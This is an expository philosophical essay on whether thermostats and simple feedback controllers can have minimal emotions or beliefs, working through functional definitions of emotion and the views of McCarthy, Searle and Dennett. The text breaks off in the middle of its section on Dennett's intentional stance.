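# Minimal Emotions in Thermostats and Simple Controllers: Graded and Stance-Relative Views

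## The thermostat problem for functional definitions of emotion

Many philosophers and psychologists define emotions functionally, by what they do. On such a definition, fear is the state that danger causes and that prepares an animal to flee, whatever the animal's body or brain is made of. A household thermostat also has an internal state with a typical cause (a cold room) and a typical effect (the heating comes on). A loose enough functional definition therefore has the awkward consequence that the thermostat has an emotion.

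Most people who notice the consequence take it as a reason to tighten the definition. A minority apply a mental word to a very simple system and stand by it, a practice one can call liberal ascription. They do not all mean the same thing by the word, and much of the difficulty is working out what each of them is committed to.

### How a simple thermostat works

A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, called the set point. It measures the actual temperature, and the difference between the two is the error. When the error grows large enough, the thermostat switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. This is a feedback loop, and engineers call the feedback negative because each correction tends to shrink the error.

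Take a set point of 20 °C. The crudest rule would turn the heating on below 20 °C and off above it, but then small jitters in the sensor's reading would flip the heater on and off whenever the room was about right. Engineers call this chattering. One standard cure, in the university course notes *Relay Control*, is a dead zone: the heater switches only after the temperature has moved some set distance past the set point. With a distance of one degree, the rule has three parts:

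- below 19 °C, turn the heating on;
- above 21 °C, turn the heating off;
- anywhere between, leave the heating as it is.

Almost all domestic thermostats use this kind of on-off control, according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, and their makers deliberately separate the two switching temperatures. The temperature can swing more widely than the gap between them, because a heating element keeps giving out stored heat after the current stops.

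Under the third part of the rule, the thermostat leaves the heating as it is between 19 °C and 21 °C, so at 20 °C the heating may be on or off. It is on if the room has been warming up from 19 °C, and off if the room has been cooling down from 21 °C. The device therefore stores one bit of memory, which records the limit the room last crossed.

### Functionalism and the vocabulary of affect

Functionalism defines each kind of mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states, not by the material that realises it. Pain, for a functionalist, is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. *Reading McDermott* (Akman, 2003) reviews a book in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott makes the point in terms of computation. Evolution built minds out of cells because cells were the available material, but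 silicon could have carried out the same computations. *Emotions Are Functional States* (Adolphs and Andler, 2018) takes a functional view of emotion in particular. This view appeals to people who study animals or robots because it lets them ask, for example, whether an octopus can be afraid without first finding in it the brain structures that matter in human fear. For the same reason, a functional definition of emotion can't exclude a thermostat merely because it has no brain.

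The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* describes how more than 170 authors worked together to find out why their field could not agree on its terms, and traced the disagreement to differences in underlying goals and assumptions. This section needs to distinguish five words.

Affect is the broadest term, covering emotions, moods, desires, preferences, pleasures and pains. Emotions, such as fear, anger and grief, are one kind of affect. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, complain that some writers confuse the two. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, contrasts a general preference for saving effort with the fear of a stampeding herd. Both are affect, but the preference is more or less permanent while the fear passes, and few people would call the preference an emotion.

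Valence is the positive or negative character of an affective state. Fear, for example, has negative valence and joy has positive valence. A feeling is an emotion as someone consciously experiences it. The Transmitter describes a textbook picture in which an event triggers an emotion, which becomes a feeling only if it is strong enough to reach consciousness. This picture allows for emotions that nobody feels, and anyone who wants to ascribe an emotion to a machine on functional grounds alone needs such emotions to be possible.

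Finally, a belief represents how things are and has no valence of its own, so someone can believe that the room is at 18 °C without minding the temperature.

### The trivialisation argument

With these terms in place, the problem takes the form of a short argument, the trivialisation argument:

1. An emotion is any state that registers how things stand relative to a goal and adjusts behaviour accordingly.
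2. A thermostat has such a state.
3. So a thermostat has an emotion.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Critics of functional definitions use the argument as a reduction to absurdity. They hold that (3) is plainly false and (2) is plainly true, so (1) must be rejected.

Premise 1 is cruder than the theories psychologists publish, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, held that all behaviour works by negative feedback, with each creature acting to keep its perceptions near certain standards. In *On emotions and PCT*, Powers (2007) holds that an emotion arises when a high-level control system has a nonzero error signal, which then resets the standards of the systems below it. When perception matches the standard, there is no error and no emotion. Without the requirement that the system be high-level and reset lower ones,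 this account is close to premise 1.

So only those restrictions exclude the thermostat, and they may not exclude every simple controller. A simple thermostat fails the test because it has a single loop with nothing beneath it. But some heating systems have two levels: a room controller uses its error to set a target water temperature, and a second controller in the boiler heats the water to that target. If "high-level" means only "above another loop", the room controller passes. To exclude it, the definition would need a further condition that says what else "high-level" requires, such as dealing with a person's relationships or career.

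Premise 2 looks safe, but a critic could object to it in two ways. The first objection is that the switch tracks the room's temperature inaccurately. When the room has warmed from 19 °C to 20.5 °C, the heating is still on, although the room is already warmer than the set point. The state of the switch depends on the last limit crossed, so it only loosely tracks the current temperature. This objection fails because premise 1 sets no standard of accuracy.

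The other objection is that the goal of 20 °C belongs to whoever turned the dial. The psychotherapy paper *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains that Powers strongly emphasized this difference between organisms, which set their standards by an internal process, and engineered devices, whose standards are supplied by a human operator. The difference is real, but premise 1 mentions a goal without specifying whose, so anyone who objects on this ground is changing premise 1 rather than disputing premise 2.

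The conclusion sounds silly, but people get used to silly-sounding conclusions. The more serious objection is that the word "emotion" no longer marks any difference. A definition that includes the thermostat also includes the float valve in a toilet cistern and the cruise control in a car. Sloman makes a parallel complaint about the popular claim that intelligence requires emotion. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, he argues, the claim amounts to the truism that action requires motivation. Similarly, saying that a device has an emotion in the sense of premise 1 means only that it contains a feedback loop, which an engineer already knew.

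### Three exits, and four ways to take the last one

One way to avoid the problem is to add conditions to premise 1. Petersen (2004), in *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion*, grants that a thermostat loosely "wants" a temperature, but reserves emotion for systems that use the match between their belief-like and desire-like states as feedback for learning. Sloman also adds a condition when he defines one class of emotions by an alarm mechanism that interrupts or redirects other processes.

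Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that function is ever enough for emotion. On this view, an emotion also requires something like a living body or conscious feeling, which no set of causes and effects can replace.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and reinterpret it. Suppose the room is at 18 °C, the switch has closed, and someone says the thermostat is discontented. Four people might agree but mean quite different things by it.

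The first reading takes the claim that a thermostat has an emotion as literally true, but only to a very small degree. The thermostat has emotion as a grain of sand has weight, which is the same sort of thing that larger objects have more of. Emotion is then graded, meaning that it comes in degrees, and anyone who accepts this reading has to explain what the degrees measure. They could measure complexity, intensity or closeness to the human case, and these may not increase together.

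On the second view, calling the thermostat discontented is a way of predicting or explaining what it will do, and the description is true only from that stance. Someone can hold this view without believing that emotion comes in small quantities. The description is justified only if it helps with prediction or explanation, and that is open to doubt for a device whose whole rule fits on three lines.

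The third agrees that the thermostat has *something*, but holds that it is a different, simpler state that deserves its own name. Ortony, Norman and Revelle offer a suitable name, "proto-affect", for the only affect found at the lowest, reactive level of control in organisms. This level governs approach and avoidance, and its affect is confined to the here and now. Even simple forms of hope and fear belong to the level above, because they involve some minimal expectation. A person who calls the thermostat's state proto-affect does not, strictly speaking, accept (3). They accept that the thermostat has the state that premise 1 describes but decline to call it an emotion, which puts them close to the people who add conditions. They differ from those people in their interest in the simpler state, which they think is worth studying as an ancestor or ingredient of emotion. *A control theory of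 the mind* develops a similar idea, in which each new type of affective state elaborates one basic control structure.

On the fourth reading, the remark attributes a minimal experience to the thermostat, the simplest possible conscious state, with no thought, concepts or sense of self. This claim is bolder than the others, and the argument cannot establish it because premises 1 and 2 don't mention experience. Accepting or rejecting (3) therefore leaves open whether thermostats experience anything.

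The best-known discussions of thermostats by liberal writers concern belief or experience, not emotion. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed to a thermostat three beliefs about the room and one goal. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) mentions love and hate as qualities peculiar to human-like motivation that programmers could probably give to computers. It never ascribes them to a thermostat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about the thermostat's beliefs and desires, and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote about its possible experience.

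Getting from any of these to emotion takes a further step. If a thermostat believes the room is too cold and has the goal of keeping it comfortable, it has an unmet goal. The simplest negative affect may be just an unmet goal that drives behaviour, or being bothered may require something more. McCarthy does not settle this. The step from experience to emotion is no smaller, because an experience may lack valence. A bare registering of cold, if there were such an experience, need not be unpleasant.

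### Four test cases

The simple thermostat, with its limits of 19 °C and 21 °C, is the hardest case for anyone who accepts the conclusion. It has two internal states and controls only temperature. Three other cases help show which features of a system make people more or less willing to speak of emotion.

The rate-sensing thermostat also compares how fast the error is shrinking with an expected rate. Suppose the expected rate for a cold room is 2 °C an hour, but because of an open window the room warms by only 0.5 °C an hour. The room is getting closer to the set point, but 1.5 °C an hour more slowly than expected, so the thermostat raises the heater's output. When the room warms faster than expected, the thermostat lowers the output. Some psychologists tie affect to this difference between actual and expected rates of progress. On their account, a person feels bad when progress towards a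 goal is too slow, which calls for more effort, and feels good when progress is faster than it needs to be, which permits some coasting.

Such a device is less exotic than it sounds. Write *e* for the error and *r* for the rate at which it shrinks. In the common design known as proportional-plus-derivative control, the heater's power, in the form that the University of Exeter gives, is

W = P × (*e* + D × d*e*/d*t*),

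where P and D are constants that the engineer chooses, and W cannot fall below zero or exceed the heater's maximum. Since *r* is −d*e*/d*t*, the right-hand side equals P × D × (*e*/D − *r*). The power is therefore proportional to the gap between a reference rate, *e*/D, and the actual rate of progress. With D at half an hour and the room one degree too cold, the reference rate is 2 °C an hour. Nobody has stored that expectation in the device as a separate number, but the heater behaves as if someone had. Cruise control, too, responds to how fast the difference from the set speed is changing, as the journal primer *Biological Systems from an Engineer's Point of View* explains. Anyone who hopes to keep emotion out of household appliances by defining it through rate of progress, and not through error, has gained very little.

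The alarm controller runs an ordinary heating system until a fault occurs, such as the burner's flame going out. It then spends an hour in a special state, even if the fault clears within a minute. In that state it shuts the gas valve, keeps the pump running, reads its sensors every second instead of every minute and ignores the household's timer. The controller is trivial to build, but this single state outlasts its cause and changes several functions at once. Many people who would dismiss the idea that a thermostat is discontented will hesitate a little longer before dismissing the idea that this controller is alarmed.

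The last case is a fly that stops feeding when a swatter approaches. Its state also replaces one activity with another. Unlike the three controllers, the fly is alive, has a nervous system and did not get its goals from someone turning a dial. Even so, Sloman doubts that there is a fact about whether a fly escaping a swat is afraid, because our ordinary concepts may not be definite enough to settle the question. If he is right about the fly, then anyone who confidently denies that the alarm controller is afraid has to base that denial on one of the differences between the two.

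## McCarthy on ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats

John McCarthy asked how much information a mental word conveys when someone applies it to a machine such as a thermostat. He wanted to build programs that reason about the world, and he thought that both engineers and the programs would need words like "believes" and "wants" to describe other programs and people. Because a thermostat is so simple, one can see exactly what using such words commits a speaker to.

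### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy argues that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He adds that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

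For McCarthy, ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. Ascription is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose workings we hardly know. He concedes that nobody needs the concept of belief to study thermostats. He still maintains that the ascription is legitimate, partly, he admits, to provoke people who regard it as sloppy thinking.

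In McCarthy's sense, an ascription carries information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it might have been in, or from the states of other machines. If "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" were true whatever the thermostat was doing, we would learn nothing from it.

McCarthy argues that mental words remain useful even when an engineer has the complete listing of a program. The listing does not show the program's current state, and simulating the program might take a billion times too long. Suppose a shared computer refuses to run someone's job. The system may believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that the user has run out of quota, or that the job needs an unavailable resource. Someone can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about the program's internals.

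In his popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) uses an example from the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn the owner that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy grants that most people could manage without the word "think", but he believes the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some customers. He does not defend all anthropomorphism, and he distinguishes the blanket example from the old belief that lightning is the hammer of Thor and from the habit of giving cars and boats personalities.

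McCarthy also refused to treat having a mind as a yes-or-no matter. In the 1983 article, he argues that if we define a mind as having most human mental qualities, we will conclude that present machines have no minds and lose whatever help our ordinary psychology could have given us. He therefore ascribes mental qualities one at a time. In the 1979 paper, he describes the machines of the day as having "rather varied little minds" and declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He is liberal in ascribing some qualities to very primitive machines, but he tries to be conservative in his criteria for each quality.

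Someone who follows this policy can ascribe beliefs to a thermostat without having to ascribe any other mental qualities to it. Ascribing an emotion to it would need a separate justification.

### Belief inside an approximate theory

McCarthy blamed much of the difficulty in defining mental words on weak methods of definition, and he proposed two new methods. One is to define a concept relative to an approximate theory. On this account, some concepts have meaning only within a simplified theory of some part of the world, and nobody can make them more precise than the theory permits.

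His everyday example is a skiing lesson. One instructor says that the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another says that he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. They share a theory of skiing that treats knees and weight as separate variables, and they use it to judge what changing one of them would have done, without trying to imagine a whole alternative world as similar to ours as possible.

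He also gives a numerical version. Suppose that *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. It equals 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are still 1. Within the theory, "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true, because the supposition means changing only *x*. In the real world, raising *x* might also raise *y* to 3, and then *u* might not be 5.

More formally, let *T* be a detailed theory whose states are *s*, and let *T*′ be a coarser theory whose states are *s*′. Wherever *T*′ applies, some coarse state corresponds to the detailed one:

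∀*s* (atp(*s*, *T*′) → ∃*s*′ corr(*s*, *s*′)),

where atp says that *T*′ is applicable and corr that the two states correspond. Some quantities then have the same value in both theories. But *T*′ may also contain quantities with no counterpart in *T*, and any attempt to define them from the detailed state will often look arbitrary. A useful concept such as deliberate action can therefore seem to vanish when someone examines it too closely.

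In many old mechanical thermostats, the dial and the room's temperature both turn the same metal coil, which carries a switch at its end. The angle of the switch does not show whether someone turned up the dial or the room got colder. A theory that gives the thermostat a belief about the temperature and a separate goal distinguishes these cases, so we can use it to work out what the thermostat would have done with a different belief and the same goal.

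### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy's other method, second-order structural definition, can be used to criticise an ascription. Let B(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. If we know how a particular machine works, we can define B case by case, matching each internal state to a belief. McCarthy thinks we cannot write a single rule of this kind that covers every machine in every environment.

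McCarthy therefore introduces a predicate β(*W*, *M*, B), which holds when B is a good account of what machine *M* believes in world *W*. Logicians call β second-order because it applies to B, which is itself a predicate of states and sentences. An account is good if the beliefs it ascribes agree with our ideas of what such a machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false. The machine does not have to contain the sentences. We choose their language for our own convenience, as we do when we describe in English what a dog believes.

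McCarthy states his criteria loosely, and wants them to stay rather vague because they have to cover a whole family of cases. The main ones are these:

- the beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another, and should be as consistent as possible;
- they should change reasonably, so that new beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations, and they should not change too fast;
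- the machine should, as far as possible, do what it believes will achieve its goals, which McCarthy treats as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...";
- the account should be economical, with as few beliefs as will explain the machine's behaviour and its changes of state.

He makes the last criterion precise for one kind of case. If B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does and more, but B₁ already accounts for all the outputs and changes of state that B₂ accounts for, we should prefer B₁. We therefore ascribe no beliefs to a stone, although without this rule we could ascribe to it any consistent set of beliefs that never changed.

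More than one reasonably good account of a machine's beliefs may exist. McCarthy therefore says that the machine believes *p* only if all such accounts agree that it does. He doesn't expect much disagreement, and compares the task to solving a cryptogram. People don't prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two different solutions "except for very short cryptograms". Searle later claimed that a set of symbols could be interpreted in unlimited ways, such as Chinese, chess or stock-market predictions. McCarthy (1990) again appealed to cryptography and replied that this is untrue of texts of substantial length. But a thermostat is so simple that it resembles a very short cryptogram, so several conflicting accounts may fit it.

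### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's example is in effect a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

| Room | Belief | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | Too cold | On |
| 19–21 °C, after being too cold | OK | On |
| 19–21 °C, after being too hot | OK | Off |
| Above 21 °C | Too hot | Off |

This account meets the criteria fairly well. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal, though the thermostat does no reasoning and communicates only commands. McCarthy denies that it has any other beliefs, including beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

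McCarthy also says the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. As the table shows, its belief between 19 °C and 21 °C is the same whether the heating is on or off, so the three beliefs do not capture the device's one bit of memory. In McCarthy's version, the thermostat sends messages to the furnace, and the furnace can keep that bit. If the thermostat keeps it, a full explanation of its output has to mention the switch as well as the three beliefs.

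McCarthy estimates that ascribing beliefs and a goal to a single thermostat brings "modest intellectual benefit." The benefit is greater across the class of possible thermostats, because the same three beliefs and goal apply whether a thermostat measures temperature with a metal strip or an electronic sensor.

The case for describing thermostats in terms of beliefs is stronger when equipment breaks. The upper floor of McCarthy's house was once too hot. Thermostats on each floor controlled the flow of hot water, and another kept the central tank at the right temperature. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold upstairs, or perhaps the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different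 part of the house for each of these hypotheses. But McCarthy does not say that the system *knew* it couldn't turn off the water, because it had no way to register the failure, report it or adapt to it. A more advanced system would be able to do all three.

He then imagines cutting the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. The thermostat can no longer affect the heating, but McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since this would help someone fix it. His excuse is that we may regard the object as a broken temperature control system rather than just a collection of parts. Such a functional description depends on what a state does when the system works, so the thermostat can still be in that state when the state no longer has its usual effects.

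McCarthy ascribes beliefs and a goal to a thermostat because a few sentences about them fit what it does. Complexity doesn't decide the matter. He notes that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, and perhaps also to a computer's hardware considered apart from its program.

### From beliefs to distress

McCarthy also wrote about emotion, but in connection with people and robots. In the 1979 paper, he thought programmers could give computers love and hate because our common-sense notions of them "translate readily" into program and data structures. Humour and the appreciation of beauty seemed much harder to him. He also separated intellect from motivation. He thought the problems humans face largely determine the structure of their intellect, so a Martian or a machine facing similar problems would need something similar. But human motivation,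 in his view, has many accidental features that a Martian might lack. In a letter, McCarthy (1975) traced the complexity of human motives to animal ancestors that acted over short periods to reduce immediate drives.

A note in McCarthy's 1979 paper discusses a proposal to simulate the theory of the psychologist William McDougall, which builds compound sentiments such as reverence out of simpler emotions. McCarthy objects that simple logical combinations of emotions are not enough. His sketch of a definition of reverence includes the beliefs that the reverent person ascribes to someone, so a thermostat that ascribes no beliefs to anyone could not feel reverence, even if we granted it simpler emotions.

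McCarthy returned to the subject in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), and the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (Technosexualities, 2011) reprints its section on emotion. In that section, he argues against Sloman and Croucher's 1981 claim that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours. McCarthy thinks that giving robots human-like emotions is possible but would take a special effort, separate from making them intelligent.

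McCarthy's argument rests on a sketch of what human emotions do. People reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time, while many others remain in the background. Some conclusions hold only until another idea comes to mind, so reasoning depends heavily on which ideas become conscious. Emotions influence which ones do. Anger, for example, brings in ideas about its target and ways of attacking it. In McCarthy's picture, substances like hormones open gates that admit whole classes of beliefs at once. An engineer could imitate panic by storing a number for the "level of fear" and letting it affect which sentences enter a robot's short-term memory. McCarthy advises against this because he wants robots to weigh danger against their other goals. He would also rather not build machines that people pity or dislike.

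On this sketch, fear could be graded, since the number could be higher or lower. But a simple thermostat has no stock of background ideas for the number to act on, and its sensor alone determines which of three beliefs it has. The alarm controller comes a little closer, because its special state makes it read its sensors more often and ignore the timer. This crudely changes which information affects its behaviour, although the controller still doesn't reason with any of it.

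The argument that follows applies McCarthy's standards to a thermostat's supposed distress, a case he did not discuss, and the conclusions are not his.

Ascribing distress to a thermostat seems to fail McCarthy's standard of legitimacy, which requires an ascription to express the same information about a machine as about a person. When we say that a woman is distressed by the cold, we convey more than that she believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. We also suggest that she finds it hard to think about anything else, that she would be relieved if the heating came on, and perhaps that she is irritable. None of this is true of a thermostat. A defender can reply that "believes" also suggests much that is false of a thermostat, such as an ability to explain what one believes, and that if McCarthy may reduce "believes" to a core meaning, others may reduce "distressed" to "has an unmet goal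 and is acting on it." The standard doesn't specify how much of the information has to match, so it cannot settle the question alone.

Economy is a better reason not to call the thermostat distressed. The table distinguishes four situations, and a new word could only pick out some of them. If "distressed" applies when the room is below 19 °C, it coincides with "believes the room is too cold". If it applies whenever the goal is unmet, it covers the top and bottom rows, as does "believes the room is not OK". If it applies until the heating goes off, since distress can outlast its cause, it covers the first two rows, as does "the heating is on". In each case, the existing description already makes the distinction. If we extend the rule about B₁ and B₂ from beliefs to emotions, we should therefore leave distress out.

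A similar argument seems to count against ascribing beliefs, since an engineer could replace "believes the room is too cold" with a description of the metal strip. McCarthy's answer is that the same belief can be ascribed to thermostats built in different ways, whereas the description of the strip changes with the design. Ascribing distress has no such advantage over ascribing the belief "too cold", which already applies across designs. Distress might also group thermostats with float valves, dogs and people, which would fit McCarthy's preference for accounts that apply to a whole family of machines, but "has an unmet goal" groups the same cases without suggesting that any of them is miserable.

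McCarthy's rule for competing accounts also counts against ascribing distress. Even if an account that includes distress is reasonably good, so is the plain account with three beliefs and a goal, which omits it, so the accounts do not all agree. "The room is too cold" does better on this test. McCarthy considers a rival account in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. If it believes that the temperature is 18 °C and should be 20 °C, "too cold" is an obvious consequence, so both accounts support it.

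More elaborate controllers have states that "too cold" doesn't capture. At 18 °C the rate-sensing thermostat may give more heat or less, depending on how fast the room is warming. To explain its output we have to mention that rate, but we can say "warming more slowly than expected" instead of "frustrated". The alarm controller is harder to describe without emotion words. The fault may be over for most of the hour that the alarm state lasts, so no belief about present conditions explains why the gas is off, the pump is running and the timer has no effect. We could ascribe a belief that a fault occurred within the last hour, plus several goals for how to behave during that time. Or we could ascribe one state of alarm with several effects. Neither account is plainly more economical, and a person who has had a fright also stays watchful and neglects routine for a while. By McCarthy's standards,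 then, we fairly clearly should not ascribe distress to the thermostat, but whether to ascribe alarm to the controller remains open.

In his 1983 article, McCarthy ascribes a borderline state of this kind to a credit card company's billing system. He calls the system "confused" because the company kept apologising to one of his colleagues for a billing error and then threatening to close the account. He has some doubts about the word, since the letters arrived over several months. He thinks it would fit more obviously if the colleague were dealing with the computer directly and one inquiry produced the apology and another the threat. "Confused" would then summarise a real inconsistency in the system's outputs, whereas calling a thermostat "distressed" would not summarise anything comparable in its behaviour.

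These standards concern information about structure and behaviour, so they can't show that a machine feels anything. McCarthy (1995) discusses qualia, the felt qualities of experience, in a revised abstract for the robot paper. He remarks that if advocates of qualia are right, robots apparently won't need qualia to behave in any way that humans do.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought the mistake came much earlier, with ascribing beliefs. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is best known for the Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols and produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

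Searle discusses the thermostat in his reply to people who say that the whole system, person and instructions together, understands Chinese. If so, he replies, the stomach may understand things too, because it can also be described as processing information. He argues that a science of the mind must be able to tell mental systems from others, and that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended only on the observer, people could treat hurricanes as mental. Searle thinks McCarthy's remark about thermostats abandons this distinction. He holds that we know humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false.

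Searle accepts that people say things like "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature", but he calls this metaphor because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we talk as if they had purposes too. Real beliefs, he says, have propositional content and conditions under which they are satisfied. They can be strong or weak, dogmatic or rational, and "nervous, anxious, or secure". Since Searle counts the capacity to be anxious among the marks of real belief, on his view a thermostat that lacks it has no beliefs on which to base a case for emotion.

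Searle returned to the example in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*. He recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three, namely that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage.

The anecdote is more funny than damaging, since McCarthy had published the same list years before. Searle's 1980 objection is not really an argument, since he says openly that he is asserting the point about thermostats without arguing for it. His demand for a clear boundary between the mental and the non-mental is more serious, and it conflicts with McCarthy's policy of ascribing mental qualities one at a time.

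McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, called the dismissal a misunderstanding. He had never held that all machines have beliefs, and he excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. He thought we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and when the beliefs satisfy axioms like those of the 1979 paper. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child understands this because they already know how people can be fooled.

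McCarthy answers those who find the thermostat case trivial by comparing it to including 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count sets with one member or none, but arithmetic works better with 0 and 1 included. In the 1983 article, the thermostat corresponds to 1 and a stone to 0.

The reply deals with the objection that mind is everywhere, because the criteria exclude many machines. It deals less well with the objection that having a mind depends on the observer, since whether belief is the *best* way to express what someone knows depends on what that person knows. A heating engineer can describe the thermostat without the word "belief", which the child needs. McCarthy can say that only the word's usefulness varies, while the fit between the beliefs and the thermostat's states is the same for both people. Searle would answer that a good fit doesn't make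 those states beliefs.

Searle and McCarthy disagree partly about the word "belief". The Alignment Forum post *Web of properties: bleggs, rubes, thermostats and beliefs* considers calling Searle's rich kind "human-like beliefs" and McCarthy's kind "simplified beliefs". Both men could then agree that a thermostat has simplified beliefs but not human-like ones. McCarthy (1987) himself headed a discussion of the subject "Ascribing (Weak) Mental Qualities to Machines".

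McCarthy (1986) gives a reason to expect more trouble in extending this approach to emotion and speaking of simplified distress. He describes belief, desire and intention as structure that we infer from behaviour without knowing about neurons, and he proposes to study intelligence abstractly, ignoring chemical effects such as those of cocaine. In his 1995 sketch, emotions work through that kind of chemistry, so an abstraction that suits belief may leave out much of what matters about fear.

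The candle example shows the difference. A child who hears that the candle has fooled the thermostat will correctly expect the thermostat to act on its mistake, and to recover when someone takes the candle away. If someone then puts an ice cube under the thermostat and tells the child that the thermostat is upset, the child may correctly expect the furnace to come on, but may also expect the thermostat to bear a grudge, or try to comfort it.

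## Dennett's intentional stance applied to simple controllers

Daniel Dennett's theory of belief is based on what he calls the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A child who expects a candle to fool a thermostat is using this strategy. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior can be predicted well enough this way does have beliefs and desires. He does not make the same claim about emotions, so anyone who wants to use his theory to argue that a thermostat can be discontented has to extend it.

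### One thermostat, three predictions

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. A simple thermostat in a room at 18 °C can illustrate all three.

From the physical stance, we predict a thermostat's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Suppose the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. Given the strip's dimensions and the properties of each metal, we can calculate that at 18 °C it bends far enough for its tip to touch an electrical contact, which starts the boiler. This method is laborious, but it works for anything, including a broken thermostat.

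From the design stance, we ignore what a device is made of and assume it will do what its designer meant it to do. Anyone who knows that this model of thermostat switches on below 19 °C can predict that the heating will be on when the room is colder than that. The prediction takes no effort, but it fails if the contacts have corroded.

From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. If it has been sensing a cold room, we attribute to it the belief that the room is too cold and the desire that the room be comfortable, and we predict that it will turn on the boiler.

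Using the intentional stance, we predict that a thermostat satisfied with a room at 20 °C will leave the heating alone. To say whether the heating is on, we need to add a belief about the boiler. Dennett is willing to grant one, whereas McCarthy said that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heating is on. Even with that belief added, we need the design stance to predict that the thermostat switches at 19 °C and not at 18.5 °C, because we can't work that out from what a thermostat ought to want.

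Dennett thinks we must return to the physical stance when a device stops working as designed, such as an alarm clock that someone has pumped full of liquid helium. McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, replied that some malfunctions don't require this. If a clock runs slow, we can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Similarly, we can often predict human malfunctions from a person's false beliefs or stubborn pursuit of a subgoal that conflicts with their main goal.

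### The lectern and the enriched thermostat

According to Dennett, a believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. In Philosophy Now, he recalls that when he presented a first version of this idea to a seminar of colleagues, all but one of them criticised him sharply.

The intentional strategy works on people and most mammals, and Dennett thinks it works on clams, which he describes as keeping their grip on their shells until they are convinced that danger has passed. It even works a little on lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Dennett starts from the fact that the strategy has some success with all of them, rather than first separating real believers from things we merely treat as believers.

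The intentional stance seems to apply to any object, but Dennett argues that using it to predict what a lectern will do gains us nothing. He gave this example in a lecture, about the lectern in front of him. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

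The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that this answer fails. Dennett (1994) replied in *Get Real* that a single successful prediction counts for very little compared with our ability to make as many new predictions as we like, most of them far better than chance, by assuming a person is rational. He calls people "voluminously" predictable in this sense.

A thermostat is a better candidate for the intentional stance than a lectern, because it does different things in different circumstances and because someone who had never seen one could predict how it would respond to a candle held near it. But it has little behaviour to predict. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment.

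Dennett points out that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Strictly, then, it believes only that some *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that to make *A* more *F* it should do *K*.

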